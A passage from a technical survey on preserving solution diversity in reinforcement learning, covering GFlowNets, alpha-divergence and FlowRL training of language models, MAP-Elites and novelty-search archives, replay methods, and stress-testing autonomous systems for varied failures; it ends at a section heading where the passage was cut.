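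Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also produces a mixture. If the entropy bonus has a weight of 1 and a finished object x earns a reward of log R(x), the optimal policy takes each route to x with probability proportional to R(x). An object with n routes is therefore sampled in proportion to nR(x) instead of R(x). Earlier work had concluded that the two methods agree only when each object has a single route.

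Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, prove that the two methods agree in general once the reward for each step includes the logarithm of the backward policy's probability for that step. In the example with blocks, this adds log 1/2 to the reward for the last step of each route to AB. That halves each route's weight from 2 to 1, so the two routes together have the correct weight of 2.

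The equivalence weakens the 2021 comparison with PPO. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that the PPO baseline had an entropy weight below 1 and no correction for routes, so it was trained toward a different distribution. They ran a corrected entropy-regularised algorithm on the same molecule task, and it found more distinct high-scoring molecules during training than three GFlowNet losses did. The 2021 result is therefore good evidence for choosing a varied target, but it doesn't do much to show that reinforcement learning can't reach one.

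Tiapkin and colleagues also show that a policy's shortfall from the best possible value equals the reverse KL divergence between its distribution over routes and the target's. When the policy generates its own training samples, the trajectory-balance gradient is, up to a constant factor, the ordinary policy gradient for this objective. Training a GFlowNet on its own samples is therefore reinforcement learning with a particular reward, and the GFlowNet can also lose solutions it stops sampling.

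A language model writes its tokens in a fixed order, so only one route leads to each text. *GFlowPO* (2026) notes that the correction for multiple routes therefore disappears. However, if the goal is to sample solutions rather than texts, each wording of a solution is a separate route to it, so the target again favours solutions with more wordings.

### Training towards the filtered model

For language models, these methods usually multiply the reward term by the base model's probability, as in the target distribution under a KL penalty. With a right-or-wrong check, the target can be the filtered model, which keeps the base model's correct answers in their original proportions. Wrong answers have zero reward, so they take no probability from correct ones, however many there are.

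Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained policies towards the filtered model with a family of measures called alpha-divergences. A setting α moves between forward KL at 0 and reverse KL at 1. If p(y) is the filtered model's probability for an answer and π(y) is the policy's, the answer earns

(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1,

with a cap of 10, and the trainer then subtracts a baseline.

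Suppose the filtered model splits its probability 95/5 between two correct answers and the policy's split has drifted to 99.5/0.5. At α = 0.25, the rarer answer gets a reward of 4.6 and the common one gets −0.03. At α = 0.999, both get almost exactly 0. A wrong answer gets −1 at either setting. Near α = 1, the reward therefore distinguishes only right from wrong, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, while a low α gives a large reward to correct answers that the policy produces too rarely.

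Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems, kept 200 for testing, and drew 256 proofs for each test problem. GRPO without a KL penalty had a much higher pass@1 than the original model, but the original model overtook it at around 16 attempts. The policy trained at α = 0.25 had the highest pass@256 of all the methods and a considerably higher pass@1 than the original model. At α = 0.999, pass@1 was similar to ordinary reinforcement learning's, usually with somewhat better coverage.

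GRPO and the α = 0.999 policy made many problems of medium difficulty easy but stopped solving some hard ones. At α = 0.25, fewer problems became easy and only three became unsolvable. GRPO with a strong KL penalty gave a similar result. On one problem the researchers examined closely, GRPO without the penalty wrote the same proof 16 times.

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the choice of divergence rather than to the target. But every α has the same ideal solution, the filtered model. That model would be right on the first attempt at any problem the base model can ever solve, so it would have no trade-off between pass@1 and pass@256. The experiment did show a trade-off, so the runs either stopped well short of the target or didn't generalise to new problems.

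A low α may have helped because the policy couldn't represent the filtered model, or because large rewards for rare successes changed the path of training. Kruszewski and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations, and suggest testing them by raising α gradually during training. Their evidence comes from one model and one type of task, and training at low α was unstable without the cap.

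### FlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapted trajectory balance to long reasoning texts. They started from a target proportional to

π₀(y) exp(15 r(y)),

where π₀ is the base model and r is the reward. This is the same target that ordinary training has with a KL penalty of 1/15, or about 0.067. The difference lies in the loss, which uses a second network to estimate the normalising total Z for each prompt.

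Two practical changes then move the target. To keep gradients from exploding on long texts, Zhu and colleagues divide the log-probabilities by the text's length L, and they replace r with a reward r̂ standardised within each group, as in GRPO. The loss is now zero when

log [π(y)/π₀(y)] = L × (15 r̂(y) − log Z).

Because of the factor L, the target no longer preserves the base model's odds between correct answers of different lengths. Suppose the base model is right 10% of the time and nearly all its correct answers are about 1,000 tokens long. To make the policy always correct, the target must raise the probabilities of these answers tenfold. The probability of a rare correct answer of 2,000 tokens would then rise a hundredfold.

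Another problem is that standardising the reward makes a text's target depend on which other samples are in its group. In a group of eight, a correct answer has an r̂ of 2.65 if it is the only correct one, and 0.38 if seven are correct.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report clear gains in average accuracy over six maths benchmarks:

| Model size | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 32.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
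| 32 billion parameters | 38.3% | 43.3% | 48.4% |

FlowRL did not score highest on every benchmark. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, the smaller model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. On a programming benchmark, pass@16 was 56.3% for FlowRL, 52.3% for GRPO and 49.5% before training, which is some evidence of better coverage.

The direct evidence on diversity is weaker. Zhu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rate the variety of all the answers to AIME problems, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO. But FlowRL's accuracy on AIME was between 11% and 24%, so at least three quarters of its answers were wrong, and the rating can't show whether FlowRL found more different correct solutions.

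The network that estimates Z is another difficulty. According to *GFlowRL* (2026), it becomes more brittle as language models grow, because it starts from random values and must learn a complicated quantity, while the policy needs only modest changes. *GFlowPO* avoids the extra network by estimating Z from each batch of samples.

### Matching within a group

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also avoid estimating Z over all possible texts. Their method, distribution-matching policy optimisation, sets a target only for the group of answers sampled for a prompt. Each answer's target share is proportional to exp(r/α), where α is now a temperature. The policy's share for each answer is proportional to the exponential of the answer's average log-probability per token. The trainer adds the squared differences between the target and policy shares to the GRPO loss.

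Li and colleagues state that perfect matching makes the policy sample answers in proportion to exp(r/α), but averaging log-probabilities over tokens makes the actual target far sharper. Take two answers of 400 tokens whose rewards differ by 0.01, with α = 1. Under the stated target, the better answer should be about 1% more likely than the other. However, matching requires their average log-probabilities to differ by 0.01 per token, which adds up to 4 over 400 tokens and makes the better answer e^4, or about 55, times as likely.

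The group target can't protect a solution missing from the group either. If all eight samples are copies of solution A, each has a target share and an actual share of 1/8, so the matching loss is zero. Li and colleagues accurately describe the method as covering modes within each group, but that description doesn't extend to modes outside it.

They tested it on ten hard optimisation problems presented as images, such as finding a short route through a set of cities, and measured how close the solutions came to those of a standard heuristic. Their method averaged 43.1%, compared with 38.9% for FlowRL and 38.4% for GRPO. The matching loss on its own scored 38.5%, so the gain came from combining it with GRPO. These scores measure the quality of solutions rather than their diversity, so the improvement may not reflect greater variety.

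Li and colleagues compared their method with GRPO and FlowRL on maths, using a different 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy was 44.5% for their method, 42.5% for GRPO and 40.2% for FlowRL, so FlowRL's advantage over GRPO evidently depends on the training setup.

### Why the right target doesn't ensure coverage

Suppose solutions A and B both have a reward of 1, so the true Z is 2 and the target produces each half the time. A policy that always produces A, together with an estimate of 1 for Z, satisfies trajectory balance on every sample it draws, since 1 × 1 = 1. The training loss is zero even though the policy never produces B. With the true value of Z, the loss on A would be (log 2)², or 0.48, and training would lower A's probability. But an estimate of Z made from the policy's own samples leaves out B's reward, because those samples never include B.

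Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026) make the same point about large problems in *Mixture of GFlowNets*. The guarantee of proportional sampling requires balance on every route, but training enforces balance only on the routes that the sampling policy visits. They tried to spread the search by training up to 64 policies. A classifier assigns each policy its own region and sends it the samples that other policies find there.

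One test was a simulated plant-breeding task with 1,024 best genotypes. With 262 million samples, this method found 39% of them. Independent policies found 31%, and a group of policies sharing their updates found 20%. The space contains only 2^20 (about a million) genotypes, so checking each one once would have found all 1,024 with 0.4% of the samples. The 1,024 differ in reward, so even a perfect proportional sampler would produce them unevenly. Still, the comparison shows how many of a policy's samples can be repeats.

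A policy can learn to sample answers in proportion to their quality when training reaches all the modes. On an easier grid task with 1,024 equally good modes, Younis and colleagues trained a mixture of four policies that spread its samples almost evenly over all the modes.

FlowRL did much worse on a grid task in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. The policy started at one corner, moved one cell at a time away from it, and chose where to stop. Four areas shared the highest reward. FlowRL put most of its samples in one of them, as GRPO did, while inverse probability scaling covered all four.

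The target may have been wrong for the task, although the collapse looks like a direct failure of distribution matching. Many routes lead to the same cell, and FlowRL's published loss has no backward policy to correct for this because text generation doesn't need one. On an 8-by-8 grid with one high-reward cell diagonally in from each corner, there are 2 routes to the cell nearest the start, 7 to each of the next two and 924 to the farthest. If all routes to these cells were equally likely, 98% of the samples would go to the farthest. If the target also included a base policy that chose each step at random, 96% would go to the nearest, because long routes are unlikely under that policy. Adding the correction for the number of routes would show whether the collapse came from the target or from sampling.

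On the HypoSpace tasks, language models write the answers, so each text has only one route. Sinha and colleagues found that FlowRL recovered fewer of the valid causal graphs (12.8%) and three-dimensional structures (26.9%) than GRPO, and slightly more of the Boolean programs (10.7%). FlowRL's target retains the base model's preferences, so some of the poor coverage may predate training.

*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a GFlowNet's samples approach the right distribution at a known rate. The proof assumes that training covers the whole space, so broad sampling is still needed.

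GFlowNet losses have the advantage that they can use training samples from sources other than the policy being trained. In the molecule experiment, Bengio and colleagues chose 5% of the steps at random during training. The same approach would ruin most long texts. If 5% of tokens were random and each random token spoiled the answer, only about 1 in 28,000 answers of 200 tokens would be unspoiled.

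Methods for text and other sequences therefore often replay stored outputs during training. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) describes a failure in which different outputs develop nearly identical openings, and counters it partly by choosing stored examples for high reward, variety and a range of lengths. Replay can keep a rare solution in training after the policy has stopped producing it, but some search must have found it first.

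## What does keeping an archive of different solutions add?

A policy assigns solutions probabilities that add up to 1, so making one solution more likely makes something else less likely. An archive stores the solutions themselves, so adding one takes nothing away from the rest. Most archive methods come from evolutionary computation, in which a program repeatedly makes random changes to existing solutions and chooses which results to keep. One of the best-known archive methods ignores the reward.

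### Searching for novelty

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search, which scores a candidate by how much its behaviour differs from behaviours already found. The score is the average distance to the candidate's nearest neighbours, both in the current population and in an archive of behaviours that were new when they appeared. Novelty bonuses for a single policy use similar scores, but novelty search works with a population of solutions.

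The best-known test of novelty search uses mazes. A small neural network steers a simulated robot for a fixed time, and the search changes the network. Ordinary search scored each network by how close to the goal the robot finished. Novelty search scored it only by how far the finishing point was from earlier ones. The mazes are deceptive because some dead ends run close to the goal. A robot stuck in one scores well under ordinary search, while the successful route initially leads away from the goal.

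| Maze | Runs solved, scoring closeness to the goal | Runs solved, scoring novelty | Runs solved, selecting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations as objective-based search. On the hard maze, objective-based search did no better than selecting networks at random. Novelty search succeeded there because the robot soon ran out of new finishing places near the start, so only networks that got further through the maze could score well. Without the two outer walls, the robot could reach endless new places outside the maze, and novelty search nearly always failed.

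A language model writing free text is like the robot in the open maze, since it can always find another wording. The descriptor, the set of measured features that defines behaviour, therefore has to leave out differences that don't matter. The descriptor can be quite coarse. When novelty search could distinguish only 16 areas of the enclosed hard maze, it still found the goal, although it needed about three times as many evaluations.

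### One best solution per cell

Novelty search doesn't require solutions to be good. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe an algorithm called MAP-Elites that looks for the best solution of each kind. The user chooses a measure of quality and a few features of interest, then divides the range of each feature into intervals to make a grid of cells. After placing some random solutions in the grid, the algorithm repeats five steps:

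1. Select a stored solution at random.
2. Mutate a copy of it.
3. Evaluate the quality of the copy.
4. Describe the copy by measuring its features, which determine its cell.
5. Replace the cell's occupant if the copy is better, or fill the cell if it is empty.

Suppose the solutions are robot designs, quality is speed, and the grid has six cells, one for each combination of three heights and two weights. The search starts with a short, light design (speed 4), a short, heavy one (speed 2) and a medium-height, light one (speed 5). Coverage is the share of cells filled, and the QD-score in this example is the sum of the stored speeds.

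| Parent | Child | Child's speed | Outcome | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | 3/6 | 11 |
| Medium, light | Tall, light | 3 | Fills an empty cell | 4/6 | 14 |
| Tall, light | Medium, light | 6 | Replaces the design with speed 5 | 4/6 | 15 |
| Short, heavy | Medium, light | 4 | Discarded, slower than 6 | 4/6 | 15 |
| Short, light | Medium, heavy | 1 | Fills an empty cell | 5/6 | 16 |

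The fastest design came from a tall one with a speed of only 3. A search that kept only the fastest design so far would have thrown the tall one away. Mouret and Clune also found in their experiments that the ancestors of a good solution often came from several distant parts of the grid.

One experiment compared MAP-Elites with three other methods on a task in which small neural networks had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". The grid sorted networks by how much wiring they used and how far they divided into separate modules. Each method had the same number of evaluations and 20 runs. MAP-Elites filled the most cells and had the best solutions in them. It also found the best single network, although one of the other methods was an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that searched only for that.

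Mouret and Clune think the ordinary algorithm did worse because the task is deceptive, so the result might not hold on an easier task. They call their paper a preliminary draft whose data may change. Random sampling came second on coverage, ahead of the ordinary algorithm, which spent most of its evaluations on variants of its best networks.

### Why the archive stays diverse

In MAP-Elites, a solution competes only with others in its own cell, so solution A can't displace solution B in another cell, however good A becomes. In an archive of 100 solutions, B is the parent in 1% of steps regardless of its quality, and it stays in the archive even if the search never selects it. Under GRPO, a rare solution is missing from most groups, and training on those groups tends to make it rarer.

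An archive preserves only the differences that its descriptor measures, because solutions in the same cell still compete. If A and B share a cell, the archive keeps the better one, or the first to arrive if they are equally good. In the example, a wheeled robot and a walking robot of the same height and weight would compete for one cell.

Hutchinson, Herrmann and Smith (2026), in *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, add that replacement by quality alone can discard a mediocre solution that would have led to new behaviours. MAP-Elites keeps such a solution if it has a cell to itself, but discards it if a better one falls in the same cell.

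### What the archive costs

Filling a whole grid takes more evaluations than finding one good solution. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, name this as a drawback of MAP-Elites. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of features. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million.

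Better mutations can reduce some of this effort. Vassiliades and Mouret argue that good solutions in different cells usually have much in common, so a search can look for new ones by combining those it already has. Hutchinson and colleagues tested this idea on simulated walking robots, with 20 runs per method. On the hardest of their three tasks, random changes alone filled 65.7% of the cells. Adding moves along the line between two parents raised this to 78.8%, and swapping whole blocks of parameters between parents raised it to 80.9%. The QD-score rose by 38% in total. On another task, three of the four methods filled every cell, so they could be compared only by QD-score.

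Noisy scores make an archive's solutions look better than they are, because each cell keeps the solution with the highest measured score. Suppose every candidate for a cell has a true quality of 0.5, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 candidates, the stored solution will have a measured quality of about 0.75, although it is no better than the others. A hundred such cells would give a QD-score of about 75 when the true total is 50. Errors in measuring the features can also put a solution in the wrong cell, and if that cell is empty, a single wrong measurement is enough to fill it.

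Guo and colleagues reduce these errors by scoring each solution three times, comparing medians, and regularly re-evaluating a tenth of the archive. In the example, using the median of three scores would lower the stored quality from 0.75 to about 0.67 but require three times as many evaluations. Fresh scores for the stored solutions would average 0.5, so a separate final evaluation is the simplest way to measure how much of a QD-score is due to luck.

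Mistakes can also spread through an archive, because stored items become parents of new ones. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) keeps an archive of maths problems for training a language model, with one cell for each kind of setting, such as professional or recreational. The quality of a problem is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it, so problems that the model solves half the time score highest. The same model writes new problems by altering old ones, which sometimes leaves a problem with an incorrect answer. To stop such errors from building up, *DÉJÀQ* regularly replaces a small part of the archive with problems from the original dataset, and chooses heavily altered problems less often as parents.

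### Gradients, and archives without a grid

Random changes are an inefficient way to improve a neural network with many parameters. Some hybrid methods, such as PGA-MAP-Elites, therefore use reinforcement learning to make some of the changes. They take a policy from the archive, improve it with policy-gradient steps, and put the result in the cell that matches its new behaviour. The archive supplies varied starting points, but the policy-gradient steps optimise all of them for the same reward.

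*Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) adapted this hybrid to problems where the exact gradient of quality is available. One task was to arrange coloured circles to resemble a picture, with five features such as colour harmony. The adapted hybrid filled only 0.19% of the cells, while two methods that also used the gradients of the features filled 4.5% and 5.9%. This suggests that following the gradient of quality alone does little to spread solutions out, although it doesn't directly test reinforcement-learning hybrids on the robot tasks they were designed for.

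Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also propose a method without a grid. Each solution gives some value to every point in the space of behaviours, and this value falls off smoothly with distance from the solution's own behaviour. The value of a point is the highest that any solution gives it, and the soft QD-score adds up these values over the whole space. Because the exact score is hard to optimise, their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises an approximation:

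Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢ fⱼ) exp(−dᵢⱼ² / γ²).

Here fᵢ is the quality of solution i, dᵢⱼ is the distance between the behaviours of solutions i and j, and the second sum runs over all pairs. The user sets γ, which determines how far apart two solutions must be to count as different.

Two solutions of quality 1 together score 1 if they behave identically, 1.63 if they are a distance γ apart, and nearly 2 if they are far apart. Two copies therefore count as one solution, as they would in a grid. Three copies score 3 − 3 = 0 because the formula subtracts the overlap of every pair, whereas the exact score would be 1, the same as for a single copy. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis show that this error shrinks as the solutions spread out.

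On the picture task, SQUAD's solutions had an average quality of 83.4, compared with at most 76.0 for the other methods. They covered 5.7% of the cells, while the highest coverage by another method was 5.9%. On a mathematical test problem with four features, methods with a conventional archive did slightly better than SQUAD. With 16 features, SQUAD had the highest scores, although its lead in QD-score over one other method could be due to noise.

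SQUAD avoids the grid, but the user still has to choose the features, and γ controls the balance between quality and diversity. The method also requires information about how small changes to a solution affect its quality and features. A checker that marks a proof right or wrong doesn't provide this, so archives of proofs and programs still mostly use cells.

### Language models as the mutation step

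Changing random characters in a program usually breaks it. A language model is a much better source of mutations because it can rewrite a program so that it still runs but works differently. At each step, the search prompts the model for a variant of a stored program, then tests the variant to determine whether to keep it. FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, find new programs and mathematical constructions this way. Other work applies archives to text. For example, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) collects varied prompts that make language models misbehave.

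The archive can hold only what the language model writes. If the model solves every problem with a loop, the cell for recursive programs will stay empty however long the search runs. Showing the model different parent programs may lead it to write programs that it would rarely write from scratch, but its tendency to write similar programs could still limit the search.

*DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested whether mixing models reduces this limit. It reports that FunSearch sends all its requests to one model, and that AlphaEvolve combines a smaller and a larger model from the same family. *DEI* instead used four models from two companies: GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

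The task was Core War, a game in which short programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. The method extended Digital Red Queen, an earlier system that uses a language model as the mutation step in MAP-Elites. The grid sorted programs by how much of the memory they touched and by the product of their length and average survival time. The model altered a stored program in 90% of requests and wrote a new one in the rest.

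In the mixed condition, each model ran its own search and sent its best program to the others after every round. Donaghy and Rastogi compared this with four linked searches that all used the same model, and with a single search that used one model. Each linked search made 62 requests per round, or 248 across the four, and the single search made 250. At the end, they merged the four archives, keeping the best program in each cell.

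| Condition | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four searches, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four searches, different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Splitting the search into four did not increase coverage unless the models differed, probably because a single model keeps returning to the same parts of the grid, even when it starts from varied parents. When GPT-5.2 received a program from another copy of itself, the program landed in a cell that was still empty only 9% of the time, compared with 45% for programs from other models. The other three models showed the same pattern, though the gap was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 35% compared with 48%.

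The QD-scores are less reliable than the coverage figures. According to a caption in the same paper, the same-model searches finished with the highest QD-score, which contradicts the table. A program's quality also depends on its opponents, and each condition built up its own set. Another limitation is that the same-model figures are averages, so the most varied single model might do nearly as well as the mixture.

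### Archives against plain repeated sampling

Donaghy and Rastogi measured what mixing models adds to an archive. They had no condition in which the models wrote every program from scratch, so their results don't show whether the archive itself improves on sampling. Guo and colleagues compared an archive with sampling on short Python programs, giving each method 500 evaluations. Plain MAP-Elites got a QD-score of 13.8 and covered 18% of the cells, while ordinary sampling from the same model got 14.2 and covered 19%, so the archive brought no benefit. Generating batches of 20 and choosing a varied selection from each did slightly better than both, with a QD-score of 16.4.

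The archive had 1,024 cells, so 500 evaluations could not have filled even half of them. A search has few good parents to build on when most of its archive is empty, so a longer run might have favoured MAP-Elites.

Guo and colleagues report a much higher QD-score of 26.3 for their own method, which adjusts a set of numbers that steer the language model. But their method may have used far more computation than the others. They say that 35% of its mutations each need nine extra calls to the model, which would add about 1,575 calls to the basic 500, but they list only 590 calls in total.

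Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *ELITEREPLAY*, found a clear advantage for an archive over sampling. Their task was to turn plain-English questions into SQL database queries, where several quite different queries can return the right result. A 4-billion-parameter base model first wrote some correct queries for each of 1,000 questions. A second language model used these to list possible approaches, including some that hadn't appeared yet.

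The search then picked an approach missing from a question's archive, showed the base model a stored query, and asked for a new one that used the missing approach. A correct result went into the cell for the approach it actually used, where it could replace a longer query. This more than doubled the number of cells that the initial samples had filled.

For comparison, Moussa and colleagues built a second collection by sampling the base model repeatedly, with the same number of generations, and then trained one copy of the base model to imitate each collection. The copy trained on the archive solved 74.6% of test questions in 128 attempts, and 92.8% on a second benchmark with unfamiliar databases. The copy trained on the plain samples scored 8 to 9 points lower.

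The difference from the Python result may come from how the search generated variants. Plain MAP-Elites fills an empty cell only when a mutation happens to land there, while Moussa and colleagues specified the approach they wanted. The list of approaches might therefore have contributed more than the archive. Giving the base model the same list, without showing it any stored queries, would test this.

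### Training a policy on the archive

An archive can be the final product if someone needs many solutions to one problem. For a language model that has to answer new questions, the stored solutions are useful only if training on them changes the policy.

The simplest archive method is the replay method that d'Aliberti and colleagues tested on ModeBench. It stores one example of each correct solution the policy finds and trains on them all equally. They call it Re:Max when they add it to the algorithm MaxRL, and Re:Dr when they add it to Dr. GRPO. The replay updates raise the average log-probability per token of the stored examples. The method needs an extra training update but no additional samples.

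Across the five tasks, Re:Max had a 90% higher pass@8 than Dr. GRPO and 1.9 times as many effective modes. Weighting the stored solutions equally mattered, as well as storing them. When d'Aliberti and colleagues instead weighted each solution by how often the policy had found it, accuracy stayed about the same on average, but the model used fewer solutions. On graph colouring, equal weighting gave about 0.6 more distinct solutions per problem.

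The additional solutions were useful when the problem changed. d'Aliberti and colleagues took eight answers from each model, then removed an option from the task, such as a colour or an ingredient. On all five tasks, models trained with replay were more likely to have an answer that still worked.

Replay did not restore the full range of solutions. On the second difficulty level of graph colouring, it raised the effective number of solutions from 1.04 to only 1.55. One limit is that the policy has to find a solution before the method can store it. The policy made 128 attempts at each problem during training, 16 in each of eight passes. Over 128 attempts, a solution with a constant probability of 1% per attempt has a 72% chance of appearing at least once, and a solution with a constant probability of 0.1% has only a 12% chance. These chances are lower if ordinary updates make a rare solution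 even rarer before it first appears.

EliteReplay, the method of Moussa and colleagues, fills its archive before training starts, when the base model still has its full variety. Training then combines GRPO with a small amount of imitation of the archive, which has a weight of 5% in the objective. Moussa and colleagues counted two correct queries as different strategies if they had different structures, such as joining two tables or nesting one query inside another. These are the results on the main benchmark:

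| Training | pass@1 | pass@128 | Distinct correct strategies in 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52–56% | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| MaxRL | 52–56% | 73.7% | 6.2 |
| Imitation of the archive, then GRPO | 56.9% | 68.5% | 3.0 |
| GRPO with replay of plain samples | 51.7% | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| GRPO with replay of the archive (EliteReplay) | 52.5% | 74.8% | 9.1 |

EliteReplay doubled the base model's pass@1 of 25.3% without lowering its pass@128 of 73.6%. Replaying plain samples did the same, with a slightly higher pass@128. EliteReplay also increased the number of distinct strategies from 3.0 under GRPO to 7.4. Plain replay accounts for about 70% of that gain, and the archive adds the rest. The archive's share may be somewhat inflated, because a query's structure helps determine both its cell in the archive and its strategy in the final count.

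The model that imitated the archive and then trained with ordinary GRPO ended with only 3.0 strategies, no more than GRPO alone, so a more varied starting point is not enough to prevent collapse. This is close to the experiment suggested earlier for finding out why training settles on one solution, in which a diverse model trains with GRPO. But without repeated runs that show which strategies remain, we can't tell whether the collapse came from amplifying an early lead or from random drift.

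EliteReplay also did well on questions it hadn't trained on. On the main benchmark, it kept 62% of the base model's correct strategies, compared with 34–39% for GRPO, MaxRL and two other methods intended to preserve diversity. All these results come from one model and one kind of task, in which the structure of an answer is unusually easy to classify.

On a benchmark of ambiguous questions, training lost some of the base model's ability to cover both meanings, even with replay. For example, "employees of a department" could mean the current staff or everyone who ever worked there. In 128 attempts, GRPO produced correct queries for both meanings on 4.2% of the questions. EliteReplay did so on 27.0% and the next-best trained model on 14.2%, but the base model managed 37.0%. Re:Max and EliteReplay protect only solutions that a search has already found.

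## When do learned testers miss failures?

When a search is looking for failures in a system, the ones it misses matter most, because users may run into them first.

One failure shows that a system is unsafe, but repairing the system or estimating its risk requires knowing what else can go wrong. Suppose a system has ten kinds of failure. One tester causes the same failure in every attempt, so it succeeds 100% of the time but covers only 10% of the kinds. Another causes a failure in only 5% of attempts, but each of the ten kinds is equally likely. After 200 attempts, the first tester has found one kind of failure, and the second has found about six.

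### Searching for the likeliest failure

Engineers test aircraft and vehicles largely in simulation, where failures do no damage but are still rare. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to find them faster. A policy controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. At each step, its reward is log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s. At the end, it gets a bonus if the system has failed. Otherwise, it gets a penalty that is larger the further the simulation was from a failure.

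The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so if the bonus is large enough, the best sequence is the most likely one that ends in failure. A simulated driver can nearly always cause a crash by swerving at the last moment, so a search that ignored probability would return many crashes that hardly ever happen.

This objective has only one best answer. Suppose the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million, small variations on it are almost as likely, and a completely different failure has a probability of one in two million. The 25 highest-scoring sequences could then all be versions of the first failure.

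Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18. The near-collisions were of several kinds, including some in which the aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot had responded to a warning. Much of this variety probably came from the 100 different starting positions, since the search returned only one path for each. In the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

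*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than the tree search Lee and colleagues had used, and did so more efficiently. But a better optimiser only gets closer to the single most likely failure, so it doesn't stop the search from finding similar failures repeatedly.

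Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, measured how repetitive the failures were in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures the search found, a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped. The car could not have avoided this.

Corso and colleagues then rewarded each failure for its dissimilarity to those already found. Their measure divides each path into segments and averages the distances between the centres of matching segments. With the same number of search iterations, the results were:

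| Kind of failure | Original reward | Reward for dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian causes the failure | 25 | 15 |
| Second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |
| Car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |

The effective number of modes rose from 1 to about 2.3, and both new kinds of failure point to mistakes by the cars. The original kind still made up 60% of the results, perhaps because the measure compares positions rather than causes and so counts the same failure a few metres away as different.

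Another option is to redefine failure. In a simpler scene with one car and one pedestrian, Corso and colleagues counted a collision only if the car had broken a set of formal driving rules beforehand. The car was blameless in most collisions found with the original reward, but had broken the rules in all of those found with the new one. Lee and colleagues have a version that looks for cases where a new system fails and an older one doesn't. Both changes exclude failures that engineers already know about or can't prevent, but neither requires the tester to find more than one of the remaining failures.

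### Sampling the whole range of failures

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) aims to sample from all the disturbance sequences that end in failure, with their relative probabilities unchanged, instead of searching for a best failure. This is the testing equivalent of the filtered model, which keeps a base model's correct answers in their original proportions.

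A diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a realistic sample in many small steps, learns to sample from this target. Failures are too rare to collect by chance, so training works in stages. The model generates disturbances, a simulator measures how close each one came to a failure, and the model trains on those that came closest, so each stage starts nearer to failure than the last.

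Delecki and colleagues compared this sampler with adaptive stress testing over five random seeds, giving both methods the same number of simulations. They measured coverage as the share of 1,000 known failures that had at least one generated sample nearby.

| Task | Method | Samples that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander | Diffusion sampler | 67% | 88% |
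| F-16 ground collision avoidance | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | Diffusion sampler | 69% | 98% |

Adaptive stress testing would be the better tester for the lander if success rate were the only measure. The disturbances that make the lander miss its pad form two groups. If the groups are about the same size, a tester that found all of one and none of the other would have a coverage of about 50%. The policy's coverage was 3%, so it found only a small part of even one group.

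On the F-16 task, the success rate of adaptive stress testing had a standard deviation of 49 percentage points across seeds, about what you would expect if two of the five runs caused a failure nearly every time and the other three hardly ever did. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because adaptive stress testing aims to find the most likely failure, not all of them. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) also favours sampling from the distribution of failures, and found that a gradient-guided sampler reached more varied failures than samplers that didn't use gradients.

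### A reward for success alone

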